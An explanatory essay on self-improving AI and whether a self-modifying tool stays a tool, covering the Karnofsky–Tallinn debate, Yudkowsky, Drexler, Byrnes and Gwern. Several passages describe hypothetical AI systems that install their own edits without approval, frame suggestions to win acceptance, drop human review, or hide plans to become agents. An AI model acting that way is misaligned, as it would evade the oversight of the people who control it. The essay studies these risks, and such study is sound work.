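# Self-improving AI: tools, agents, and the risks of programs that modify their own code

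## What are a tool, an agent and self-improvement?

Self-improving AI refers to artificial intelligence systems that help change themselves to perform better. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, notes that the theory came decades before any system that could plausibly attempt self-improvement. Researchers have now built programs that edit parts of their own code, and AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones.

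An older argument about AI safety distinguishes software that only gives advice, which a person decides how to use, from software that acts. Many people find the first kind less worrying. A program that changes itself is hard to classify because it seems to act at least on itself. Whether this difficulty is real or only verbal depends largely on how "tool" and "agent" are defined.

### Tools, agents and oracles

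Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The relevant part circulates as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. By his definition, both kinds of program first calculate, from the available data, which action would score highest on some measure. A **tool** then summarises the calculation for a person, including the action's likely consequences and the main alternatives, whereas an **agent** carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to take it, change the settings or ignore it.

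A year earlier Karnofsky had written his tool out as a few lines of pseudocode (a program sketched in near-English) in an email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype. In the version that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed, the program first turns the user's request into a scoring function $U$. It then goes through a list $A$ of possible actions, predicts from a fixed body of data $D$ what each would lead to, scores the predicted outcome and keeps the best:

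$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; U(\text{predict}(a, D))$$

The last line of the program is *report*($a^*$). Replacing it with *execute*($a^*$) turns the program into an agent. The definition does not depend on intelligence. A short script that checks a server and sends an email when the server fails is an agent, though a very stupid one, and a tool could in principle be far more capable than its users. Karnofsky remarked that only the prediction function had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. When he asked Tallinn which part of the program concerned him, Tallinn named that function.

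The data $D$ are fixed because a program that collects more information on its own is already acting. Karnofsky's tool instead recommends further data collection to its user. He did allow it a short list of simple, safe, predetermined actions for fetching data, which makes the definition slightly less clear.

An **oracle** is a system whose only output is answers to questions. Karnofsky mentioned the term, which was already in use, in a phone call with Tallinn in May 2011. Tallinn later cited a classification by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set oracles beside "genies", which fulfil wishes, and "sovereigns", which have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. In 2011 Karnofsky was willing to call his tool a form of oracle. In 2012 he insisted that the two differ, because the Singularity Institute's writings on oracles seemed to him to describe an agent locked in a box, or an agent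 with a carefully built desire to answer helpfully. These positions are compatible, because "oracle" describes only a system's output, while Karnofsky's "tool" also rules out any inner drive to bring something about. A tool of his kind that answers questions is therefore an oracle, but other oracles could have such a drive.

### Base model, harness and evaluator

A present-day AI system that writes software has two quite different parts, whereas Karnofsky and Tallinn could talk of "the program" as one thing. The **base model** is a language model, a very large collection of numbers called *weights* that training has adjusted until the model continues text in useful ways. On its own, it takes in text and produces text. The **harness** is the ordinary code and instructions around the model that let it use tools and take many steps in a row. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) lists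 the usual components of a harness as standing instructions, the tools the model may call (to edit a file or search the web, for example), the control flow that determines what happens after each step, automatic checks, and settings such as which model handles which subtask. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites the documentation of Claude Code, a coding product from the AI company Anthropic, which describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

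*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds no single agreed definition of "harness". It notes that some writers use "scaffold" only for what developers assemble before the system runs and "harness" for what runs it, but this distinction tends to blur in practice.

*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* also adopts the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", but uses "agent" more loosely than Karnofsky does. In his sense, a model whose harness only displays its suggestions is a tool, and it becomes an agent if the harness runs them. So the last line of his pseudocode is now usually in the harness, where a programmer can change it without changing the model. Tallinn anticipated something like this in 2011, when he asked whether it wouldn't be trivial to turn Karnofsky's tool into an agent by adding a main loop that queries it and acts on the answers. Karnofsky replied, "Probably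 though not definitely".

Self-improvement also needs an **evaluator**, which scores each proposed change. It can be a suite of automatic tests, another model or a person. The choice matters because "better" in effect means whatever the evaluator rewards. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, raised the possibility that people might also ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better". After a few generations, the resulting systems could look quite unlike the original.

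### The improvement cycle

Take a coding assistant, a base model in a harness, whose programmer asks it to improve its own source code. Suppose that its search function returns whole files when the model needs only a few lines, so that the model runs out of room on large projects. An improvement then takes four steps:

1. **Propose.** Someone or something writes a change, here a new search function that returns only the matching lines.
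2. **Test.** The evaluator scores the changed version, for instance on a hundred programming tasks with known solutions.
3. **Accept.** Someone or something decides whether the change stays.
4. **Install.** The changed version replaces the old one and does the work from then on.

The **successor** is the version that a change produces, whether it differs from its parent by one function or in every part. People can be heavily involved in the four steps or hardly involved at all.

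| Step | Assistant as a tool | As a supervised agent | As an unsupervised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant |
| Test | Programmer | Assistant | Assistant |
| Accept | Programmer | Programmer | Assistant, or a fixed rule about scores |
| Install | Programmer | Assistant | Assistant |

A **human in the loop** is a person whose decision the cycle needs before it can continue. The first two columns have one and the third does not. A programmer who only receives a log of the changes each evening is not in the loop in this sense. The test row is a judgement call. Running tests is an action, so a strict tool would leave it to the programmer, but Karnofsky's allowance for a few safe, predetermined actions might cover tests in a sealed-off copy of the system. The table also doesn't show who wrote the tests or started the cycle. People may well have done both even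 in the last column, which is why *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) asks anyone who calls a process autonomous to specify how much humans are involved and where.

A system improves itself only if it installs the improvement. An assistant that rereads its answer and corrects a mistake has improved that answer, but it will make the same mistake again tomorrow. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls this local improvement and contrasts it with "persistent system adaptation", in which the update carries over into later work. *Self-modification* is a broader term than either kind of improvement, covering any change a system makes to its own code, instructions or weights, including a change for the worse.

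### What the change touches

The search function is part of the harness. Harness changes are the easiest to follow because they are made in ordinary code or text, which a programmer can read and undo. People have always made such changes by hand, inspecting failed runs and rewriting prompts and tools. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes the newer approach, in which the system itself may rewrite the harness's running code. In *Self-Harness* (2026), for example, a loop runs the current harness on a set of tasks, sorts the failures into patterns, and has the same model propose small edits to address them. The loop adds the edits that pass the evaluator to the next version of the harness and only logs the rest. The weights and the evaluator do not change.

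A model's weights are usually changed by further training, sometimes on material that the model itself has generated or graded. This produces a new set of numbers, and no one can tell what has changed by reading them, as a programmer can with an edited function. More direct methods exist on a small scale. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a 2022 design by Irie and colleagues, a "self-referential weight matrix", which modifies its own weights, including the ones that produce later modifications. Its designers left a dedicated measurement of self-improvement to future work.

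An AI system can also help to train a new base model. It may write the training code, prepare the data or run the experiments used to choose the design. The old model stays the same, and its successor is a separate system that may share no weights with it. In the coding assistant example, the programmer would ask the assistant to help build the model that will replace its current one, instead of asking for a better search function.

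### Recursive self-improvement, strict and broad

An improvement is *recursive* when it also makes the system better at producing further improvements. The new search function plausibly qualifies, because the assistant will use it the next time it searches its own code. A change that only made the assistant's error messages more polite would not qualify.

Definitions of self-improvement differ in how much evidence they require. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires only that a system take part in modifying itself, keep the modification and use the revised version in later work and later improvement. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) requires that a change the system keeps alter how the next improvement comes about. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) has the strictest definition. It requires the successor to make a comparable further improvement with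 less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and such gains must continue over a sequence of successors. The coding assistant meets the first definition once the programmer installs the change, but only measurement over several rounds could show whether it meets the third. The third definition seems the most useful for judging claims that an intelligence explosion is approaching, because a loop can satisfy the other two and still stop producing gains after two rounds.

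A larger disagreement concerns the "self". The strict sense comes from *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute. He imagined an AI asked to write a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories. This is like any other programming problem, except that the AI's own memory runs on X. If it finds a better algorithm, it can rewrite its own code to use it. Until then, its programmers have designed its thinking, much as natural selection designed the human brain. From then on, the AI is its own designer. Yudkowsky contrasted "rewriting your own source code in RAM" with inventions such as farming or science, which made people more productive but didn't change their brains.

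He illustrated what the loop adds with a bond. An owner who spends the interest collects a total that grows in a straight line, $y = mt$. An owner who buys more bonds with it makes the rate of growth depend on what has already accumulated:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = my, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad y = e^{mt}$$

Yudkowsky added that he did not think solving equations like this could describe a self-improving AI. Such equations only show why a feedback loop may depart from past trends.

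In 2026 AI laboratories mostly use the phrase more broadly, for AI that helps build the next AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, defines recursive self-improvement as a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that the company has not reached that point. Mint reported in September 2026 that some companies use a much looser definition, counting any feedback from AI on the improvement of models, by which standard the process has been under way for years. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that the "self" in its use of the term is purely structural, meaning that the process of improvement feeds back into itself, whichever individual system makes the improvements.

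In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen argues that the broad usage leaves out the essential part of Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the system understands the algorithm it runs on. A present-day language model has no special insight into its own weights. When it helps with AI research, it curates data and tunes settings much as a human researcher would. Lermen expects this help to speed up AI development substantially, but expects the process to be slower and less predictable than in Yudkowsky's scenario.

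He is right that the two differ, but it is less clear that he is right about which came first. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that Good's 1965 idea was about machines that help to design better machines, and did not require one program to rewrite its own code. Yudkowsky himself was not always strict. Three days after the essay, the economist Robin Hanson published a post, under which he pressed Yudkowsky for a precise definition. Yudkowsky answered that a recursive process has a new feedback loop from the end of a chain of improvements back to near its start, and gave "minds making minds" as his example. Hanson replied that this description would also fit better transport, which allows more specialised industries, which in turn improve transport.

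The coding assistant falls between the two senses. It rewrites its own source code, but only the harness, and most of what one would call its thinking happens in weights that it doesn't change. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, a forum discussion, separates an "easy" form (AI researchers build other, better AI) from a "hard" one (an AI alters its own design and keeps its memories and goals). One commenter prefers to speak of a continuum, and mentions that some people already see an early, partial form in Claude Code writing most of the code used to improve it. Another asks how creating a new version of oneself differs from creating a successor, which is not obvious for a program that anyone can copy.

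### Two meanings of "coherent"

The question of whether self-improving tools are coherent can mean two things. One is *conceptual coherence*, or whether the description is free of contradiction. "Married bachelor" contradicts itself, and someone who thinks a program cannot change itself without becoming an agent will say that "self-improving tool" does too.

A system has *coherent preferences* if its choices are consistent enough that one can describe it as maximising a single expected utility. This means one can give every outcome a number, weight each number by the outcome's probability, and find that the system picks the option with the highest total. Suppose the coding assistant prefers a faster version of its code to a shorter one, a shorter version to a more readable one, and a more readable version to a faster one. No set of numbers fits those choices, and the assistant could go on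 rewriting itself in a circle, each time replacing its code with a version it prefers. A programmer could build such an assistant by accident.

However, fitting a utility function to a program's behaviour does not prove that the program works by maximising it. Karnofsky remarked that one could fit a utility function to the actions of Google Maps, "as to any set of actions", although the program does not work by maximising any single quantity.

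## Can a tool improve itself and remain a tool?

The suspicion that "self-improving tool" contradicts itself rests on a short argument:

1. A tool carries out nothing except its report.
2. A program that improves itself carries out a change to itself.
3. Therefore no tool improves itself.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who wants to keep the phrase has to reject or qualify one of the premises.

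Taken literally, the premise about tools rules out every program. Google Maps constantly changes a computer's memory while it scores routes, and nobody calls that acting. Karnofsky therefore needs to distinguish calculating from acting, and he did so in his emails to Tallinn. He wrote that to compare several courses of action, a computer must be able to estimate what each would lead to without performing it, as people do. This works well for routes, since a program can evaluate a drive without anyone driving it. It works less well for code, because often the only reliable way to find out what an edit does to a program is to run the edited program, so the calculation already involves some acting.

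Whether the premise about improvement is true depends on what "improves itself" means. If the program has to install the change, the premise is true by definition and the contradiction is real. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* uses a looser definition that lets someone else install the change, which makes the premise false and removes the contradiction. People use the looser sense in ordinary speech too, as when they say that a patient who had laser surgery has done something about her eyesight, although the surgeon did the cutting. Karnofsky and Tallinn argued about the remaining question, whether a program that only suggests changes to itself would remain limited to suggesting them.

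### The 2011 exchange

In their phone call of May 2011, Karnofsky asked Tallinn why a system that could calculate the consequences of actions shouldn't simply report them. Tallinn answered that harmful side effects become very hard to rule out once a system can inspect and rewrite its own source code. Karnofsky thought this added another assumption, that a sudden leap in machine ability would have to come from a program rewriting itself. Two days later he offered arithmetic as a counterexample. Computers overtook people at it practically overnight by using faster and more reliable hardware to run procedures that people already understood. He suggested that a good enough procedure for making predictions might arrive in the same way.

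Tallinn replied on 13 May that such an oracle could be in one of three situations:

- It is too weak to predict what changes to its own code and hardware would do. In that case it isn't really more powerful than its creators, and there is no sudden leap.
- It can predict those effects better than its developers can, and it makes the changes. This is the classic runaway scenario.
- It could find such improvements but refrains, because protective mechanisms limit its resources or its ability to examine itself.

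Karnofsky accepted the division but didn't see why an oracle that refrains from improving itself would need protective mechanisms. He was picturing a two-line program that calculates a prediction and prints it. Tallinn conceded the point and reworded his description: the oracle might refrain for any reason, including the lack of any "drive" to improve itself. But he thought the situation was inherently unstable, because someone could connect a trivial "master" program that asks the oracle for improvements to its code, installs them and asks again. The oracle would then be part of a system that rewrites itself, even though nobody had changed the oracle's code to set this up.

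Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't drive anyone's car unless the owner connects it to the controls, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". This is probably his weakest claim in the exchange, since programmers now routinely connect language models to harnesses, which are master programs for them. Still, Tallinn's argument shows only that people can easily build an agent out of a tool, not that the tool was an agent all along. In June Tallinn agreed that a tool of Karnofsky's kind was possible, "just like an asteroid strike is".

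They also disagreed about whether the tool would be good at improving itself. Tallinn suggested that the obvious way to make it more powerful was to ask it for better source code. Karnofsky answered "Maybe", arguing that a program might be able to cure every disease but unable to find a change to its prediction function that it *knew* to be an improvement in every domain. He expected that function to be a copy of the human one, which had developed through millions of years of trial and error in the real world, a process he thought no program could repeat quickly. A chess program can learn by trial and error because its designers can simulate chess perfectly. Since they can't simulate the whole world, they would have to understand what general intelligence consists of before they could score changes to it.

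Tallinn replied that human thinking is a recent product of evolution and so is unlikely to be the best possible. He added that evolution had to build it from unsuitable materials, and selected for the survival of genes rather than for clear thought. A non-human mind that could follow very long chains of inference would probably notice easy improvements that people had missed. Karnofsky accepted some of this and ended up giving a substantial probability to either outcome. He had also argued that superhuman chess programs came from people writing the right algorithm, not from programs learning from the rules alone. DeepMind's AlphaZero became a counterexample in 2017, when it learned chess by playing against itself. Karnofsky's point about scoring has held up better. Programs have improved fastest where an evaluator can measure improvement easily and reliably, which is still not possible for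 "more intelligent in every domain".

By the end of June, Karnofsky and Tallinn had mostly stopped debating the conceptual question. Karnofsky expected developers to use an early general AI wherever this was clearly safe, for instance by asking it to suggest improvements to itself and then evaluating them. Tallinn doubted that events would go that way. The first general AI would have to be a tool with no side effects, and nobody could use it to build another kind of AI. He put the probability of all this below 10% based on the number of conditions alone, and probably below 1% after weighing other evidence. Karnofsky thought most of their differences came from philosophy and intuitions about how people behave, and had little to do with computer science.

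### A process that ends in a tool

Karnofsky went further in 2012. According to *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, people could plug a tool into a quite powerful self-improvement process that would stop after a set number of rounds, or at a set "intelligence threshold", and produce a new tool. He therefore rejected the inference that a self-improving system must be an agent.

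He did not spell the process out, but it is simple enough to write down. Let $T_k$ be the tool after $k$ rounds, $q$ the question "How could this program be improved?", and $I$ whatever installs the answer. Each round then has the form

$$T_{k+1} = I\big(T_k,\; T_k(q)\big)$$

and a process of ten rounds hands over $T_{10}$. Here $T_k$ only answers a question, while $I$ acts. The process as a whole is therefore not a tool while it runs, even if its product is one.

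$T_{10}$ is a tool if $T_0$ was one and $I$ never turns a tool into something else. The programmers could try to guarantee this by letting $I$ replace only the prediction function, so that the last line of the program is always *report*. That guarantee would hold for any number of rounds, but limiting the rounds is still useful because it gives people a finished program to examine before anything further happens.

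The guarantee can fail in two ways. If $I$ may replace any line of the program, an edit could change *report* to *execute*, or alter the line that counts the rounds. And if a new prediction function contains commands that do more than calculate, such as opening a network connection, the program will have acted before it reaches its last line. Tallinn worried about this in 2011, when he called the prediction function "a rug" under which all the potential problems had been swept. The programmers would therefore have to restrict both which lines $I$ may replace and what the new code can do when it runs.

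Stopping at an intelligence threshold is harder than stopping after a count of ten, because it requires a measure of intelligence. Karnofsky's own argument from the year before implies that nobody could define such a measure without already understanding what general intelligence is.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) took "tool AI" to mean a planning oracle that does not modify itself. He therefore did not quite answer the claim about a process that stops, although two of his arguments are relevant to it.

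One objection is that the instruction to make suggestions and do nothing else is "just more English". It sounds like a specification because a person would know how to follow it. A programmer would need to specify something like a program that models the user and the world, predicts how well the user's beliefs will match the world after each possible explanation, and selects an explanation on that basis. On this description, the explanation is itself an action, which the program chooses for its effect on a person. Karnofsky had seen one demanding component, the prediction function, but Yudkowsky counted four that nobody had specified: understanding what the user wants, modelling the world, finding a good plan without checking every possible one, and explaining the plan.

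He borrowed an example of what could go wrong from a commenter. A patient asks an oracle for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle answers that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. The oracle's answer may have been entirely accurate. The corresponding worry about self-improvement is that a program would describe an edit to its own code in whichever way makes the programmer most likely to install it.

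Karnofsky answered that his tool's second instruction is to summarise a calculation, which doesn't involve maximising anything. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) likewise holds that developers can optimise advice without optimising it to win acceptance. So Yudkowsky's objection applies only if something selects the tool's reports for their effect on the reader. That is a real possibility today, because developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers.

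Yudkowsky also argued that a superhuman planner must be able to do original research and write new code. Google Maps doesn't check every route, and no planner could check every possible action, so a planner is only as good as its search method. His example was the Rubik's Cube. Mathematicians needed 15 years to prove that some positions take at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. Nobody's innate planning ability is enough to do this, so the mathematicians had to study the structure of the puzzle and write new code.

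It is debatable how much this weakens the idea of a tool. Yudkowsky himself noted that people solved the cube without modifying themselves, so writing new code is different from rewriting oneself. But the planner has to run its new code to calculate the answer, before anyone has seen a report. If it then deletes the code, it has only improved one answer, but if it saves the code for the next question, it has changed itself without anyone's approval. A programmer might make the planner save code just to speed it up, without thinking of this as self-modification.

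### Five arrangements

These arguments are easier to judge against particular cases. The five cases below differ in where the change comes from, what installs it, and what ends the process.

| Arrangement | What works out the change | What installs it | What ends the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compiler that compiles itself | A programmer | The programmer | The programmer |
| An automatic search over settings | The search program | The search program | A fixed budget |
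| A person pasting in suggested edits | The assistant | The person | The person |
| A loop that stops after ten rounds | The assistant | The loop | A counter |
| A loop without end | The assistant | The loop | Nothing in the program |

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions a machine can run. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so they can translate themselves. Suppose a programmer adds a better method of producing fast code. She runs the old compiler on the new source code and gets a compiler that produces fast programs but is itself slow, because the old one made it. She then runs this new compiler on the same source code and gets one that is also fast. Another run would normally produce an identical file, so the gains stop there. Tallinn compared this to using early versions of an AI in its own development. Karnofsky replied that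 such cases involve people and computers working together, which is very different from a program that modifies itself, unaided, until it is smarter than its makers. He seems right about compilers. The compiler contributes to its own improvement, but only by translating code that implements the programmer's idea. Yudkowsky's complaint about English doesn't apply either, since the definition of a programming language determines what a correct translation is.

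Automatic searches over settings are a harder case for Karnofsky. Before training a model, developers have to choose settings such as how large each correction should be. A search program can try many combinations, train a model with each and keep the best. It doesn't stop to report each choice, so strictly by Karnofsky's definition it is an agent. Yet he expected developers to build "specialized sub-intelligences" that would run loops to improve particular parts of an AI, and he considered this safe. Such searches look safe because they can only choose from a list of options. Drexler noted in 2019 that people still had to define what these programs searched over, and he expected this to continue for some time. Most of these searches also improve a separate model. A search would improve itself only if it adjusted its own settings, and even then it could only pick from the list.

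If a person pastes in the edits an assistant suggests, the assistant is the kind of tool Karnofsky described. A commenter on his 2012 objection wrote that the program could output the code it would choose to rewrite itself with, but people would have to make the change. The assistant remains a tool no matter how careless the person is. But a programmer who pastes in every edit unread is doing the job of Tallinn's master program, only more slowly. Yudkowsky said he had not got far in working out precisely what is gained when a person approves a suggestion.

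The ten-round loop is the process Karnofsky proposed in 2012. While it runs, it installs changes without anyone's approval, so the assistant and loop together are an agent. Afterwards, if the restrictions on its edits have held, the result is a new tool. This arrangement is coherent, but the counter limits only how long the agent acts. An edit in the third round could still delete the programmer's files.

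Without the counter, the loop never ends, which is the runaway scenario that Tallinn described. The assistant inside may be as much of a tool as before, since each version may only answer the question that the loop sends it, but nobody ever receives a finished tool. Someone who calls the ten-round loop a tool and the endless one an agent is therefore using a criterion other than Karnofsky's definition, probably whether people get another chance to decide.

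### Asking in the third person

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a design meant to let a tool help improve itself while remaining a tool. The oracle learns to predict data about the world, such as the contents of the internet, but its model of the world has no special entry for itself. Its users ask for the most likely scenario in which, for example, someone discovers a cure for cancer within ten years, and then try the cure described. To improve the oracle, they ask in the third person how scientists might make "this type of system" better. They could even give it a recording of its own calculations, and they carry out its suggestions themselves.

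Byrnes called this recursive self-improvement, which it is under the looser definition. It also bears on Tallinn's earlier argument that any AI as intelligent as people would clearly think of reprogramming itself. A system without a concept of itself might think of reprogramming an oracle of a certain type, but it would not think of that oracle as "me".

A commenter who agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe replied that no one knows how to build one. The commenter added that two of Byrnes's three examples could well develop models of themselves, because knowing that one affects the world helps in predicting it. Byrnes described the post as brainstorming and withdrew his remaining example. He had also recommended that users ask what people *without* AI oracles would discover, so that the system wouldn't have to reason about itself. But asking it how to improve this type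 of oracle, with a recording of its calculations attached, brings that reasoning back. Each successor would also have to be self-unaware. Byrnes hoped that developers could verify this property rigorously, and his proposal requires them to do so for every successor.

Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* makes the same suggestion without relying on self-unawareness. If an oracle isn't powerful enough, its users can ask it for advice and build a more powerful successor themselves. Byrnes was answering the argument that tools can't compete with agents. In 2022 he added a note that the post had some errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

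### Improvement without a self

The engineer K. Eric Drexler thinks AI can help to improve AI without any system having to improve itself. AI research and development consists of many separate tasks, such as preparing data, choosing settings, writing code and running tests. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate these too, and every one that it speeds up helps to produce better AI. Drexler calls this "recursive technology improvement" and distinguishes it from an agent improving itself. In his model, called comprehensive AI services, some services develop new services, and "stable systems build stable systems". A translation program doesn't need the machinery for developing translation programs, and developers can test it thoroughly because it doesn't change during testing.

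In his 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler pointed to AI systems that designed parts of neural networks better than human specialists could. These systems made AI better at making AI, but none of them was trying to become more intelligent. They improved a "technology base", which he said is not in itself an agent. His later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* adds the example of programs that took over the calculus of training, which researchers had once worked out by hand for each kind of model. In both cases, people pass the gains from one tool to the next.

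This is a rather neat answer to the contradiction argument. If no single program both proposes a change and undergoes it, improvement can be recursive while every program involved remains a tool. But the separation is a design choice, and people could build systems without it. A coding assistant that helps write its own harness is both the developer and the product. Drexler acknowledges in the later essay that language models now write code, use tools and help train other models, which puts many of his separate services in one program. A collection of services could also carry out all four steps of the improvement cycle without a person. Drexler argues that such a collection still needn't behave like a single agent pursuing a goal, though his 2019 report lists the conditions for avoiding "emergent agent-like behaviors" as a subject for further study. *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing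 AI safety* is broadly sympathetic but finds his texts more confident about the future of AI than anyone should be.

Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, advocate "co-improvement", in which AI systems and human researchers do AI research together and both get better at it. They say this goal is safer than self-improvement and easier to reach.

"Self-improving" and "tool" can go together because "self-improving" usually describes a whole system, while "tool" describes one program in it. A programmer who pastes in edits, the assistant and the computer they use form a system that improves itself, and the assistant is still a tool. If both words have to apply to the same thing, and improving oneself includes installing the change, they contradict each other.

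This argument depends partly on where we draw the boundary of the program. If a programmer moves the loop into the same file as the assistant, the system does exactly what it did before, but people will now say that the program improves itself. The boundary doesn't affect whether the next change can take effect without a person doing something. It also matters little whether the improved system is the same one as before. Tallinn pointed out in June 2011 that an AI might set off an intelligence explosion by programming *another* AI, without changing its own code. Drexler agrees that an intelligence explosion doesn't require self-modification. He concludes that developers have no good reason to build self-modifying agents, whereas Tallinn saw one more way that a tool that never rewrote itself could still lead to a runaway process.

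## What pushes a self-improving tool towards becoming an agent?

Even if self-improving tools are possible, they may be rare or short-lived. An owner could let a tool carry out its own suggestions, and if owners who do so get better results, others have a reason to copy them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen calls the use of tools an unstable equilibrium for this reason. He argues mostly that people will choose agents because agents act and learn better than tools.

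### The cost of waiting for a person

People usually want a result more than they want advice. A driver who asks for a route wants to be at the destination, and an investor has little use for an excellent recommendation that expires in a few microseconds. An agent delivers the result without waiting for approval, and waiting becomes more costly as software gets faster. Gwern explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule about how far the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If a person takes up a fraction $h$ of the time and everything else becomes $s$ times faster, the process as a whole speeds up by a factor of

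$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

which never exceeds $1/h$. So if a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the program can more than double its speed.

Suppose each improvement cycle takes the coding assistant ten hours, and the programmer then needs an hour to review the result. If the assistant becomes a hundred times faster, its work takes six minutes, but her review still takes an hour. The whole cycle is now ten times faster, and her review takes up about nine-tenths of it. Her employer, who had little reason to skip the review before, now has a strong one.

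Review can also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", people play with a program's help. Gwern recounts that grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, while later players mostly picked from moves the program suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. Chess has a clear winner, so players could see when they had become a hindrance, but it is much harder to tell whether a code reviewer prevents more harm than her delays cause.

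In 2011 emails with Karnofsky, Tallinn added competition to the argument. He suggested that rival groups with powerful planning tools would feel enormous pressure to cut the time each tool spent waiting for a person. They would also try to improve their tools' predictions and sabotage their rivals. Karnofsky agreed but didn't think this mattered much, because he doubted there would be several reckless groups. He thought the first group to switch on such a tool could probably use it to take control of the world, including any rival projects.

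Most software has stayed passive, which is an objection to the idea that tools tend to become agents. Spreadsheets and word processors do nothing until someone uses them, and no version that acts unprompted has replaced them. Automated trading programs do act unprompted, but their owners don't want them to have their own aims, since such a program might lose the owner's money or break the law. Competition therefore gives people a reason to build software that acts for them, but not software with its own purposes.

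This narrows Gwern's argument considerably, but the argument still largely applies to self-improving tools because they resemble the trading program more than the spreadsheet. Their owners repeat the same cycle, each gain can help with the next, and a rival's cycle may be faster. Even with no aims of its own, a trading program is an agent by Karnofsky's definition. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the shift from tools to agents.

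### Learning as a kind of action

Gwern's second argument is that a program that can choose its data may learn far more from far less of it than one that learns from a fixed collection. Suppose a program has to find the melting point of a material, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, from tests that show only whether the material is solid or liquid at a given temperature. If it runs each test at the midpoint of the remaining range, it can locate the melting point to within a degree in ten tests. If it picks temperatures at random, it needs roughly a thousand. In general, reducing the error to $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ tests at random temperatures, but only on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ at midpoints.

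Gwern finds similar choices at every level of machine learning. A program can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on, how long to calculate, which examples to train on and what design to use for the next program. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games. It then reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that weren't in the collection. Gwern also gives the example of a robot arm, where a million random movements would probably not include a single successful grip, so a program that only studied the recordings would never learn to pick anything up.

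But the argument counts as "actions" some things that a tool can do. Concentrating on part of an input, for example, is calculation by Karnofsky's definition. In the melting-point example, the program only has to name the next temperature, and a person can run the test. The gain comes from choosing the temperatures well, and the only drawback of involving a person is the waiting discussed earlier, in this case ten delays. The argument is strongest when there are too many choices for a person to pass on by hand, as when a program picks its own training examples or tries out thousands of designs. Much of the work of improving an AI system is like this, which makes it harder to keep a self-improving program as a tool.

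Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can choose to do nothing except report. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act, and must look far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. But the proof compares only performance. Someone who chooses a tool gives up some performance for the assurance that the program won't act, which an agent that has learned to hold back doesn't offer.

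The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied that most of the intelligence in these systems comes from prediction on static data. His example was GPT-3.5, the model behind an early version of ChatGPT. He estimated that 99.9% of the computing needed to build such a system went into training the underlying predictor, which he called an "intelligence forklift". A light adapter then turned it into a chatbot. Barak did not deny that people would build agents, or claim that a person must always be involved. He expected agents and large static models to specialise, with the static models supplying most of the intelligence.

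The 99.9% figure is probably out of date, because developers now use reinforcement learning more, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. But even if Barak is right about where the intelligence comes from, that doesn't make tools any more likely to remain tools. If almost all the expense goes into the predictor, its owner can turn it into an agent for almost nothing, as Tallinn said of adding a "master" program.

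### When the best plan is to use the tool as an agent

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave a different reason in *Tools want to become agents*. When someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with her money, energy and influence, the tool is itself one of her resources, and possibly the most powerful. So for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent that pursues it. The plan could do this indirectly, by recommending that she copy the software into another system, or by arranging things so that she consults the tool constantly and always takes its advice.

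The basic argument applies even to a tool that has no desires. In Karnofsky's pseudocode, "connect this program to the controls" is one of the actions on the list, and it gets a high score if the program predicts that it would work. In a commenter's similar example, a machine has one module for each of two kinds of problem. Its owner asks it to solve a problem of the first kind as cheaply as possible, so it sells the second module on eBay. This is foolish, since the owner may need the module tomorrow, but it follows directly from the request. Armstrong also suggested that a tool might hide this part of its plan, depending on the preferences its programmers gave it. Hiding it would require a preference for having the plan adopted, which Karnofsky's tool doesn't have.

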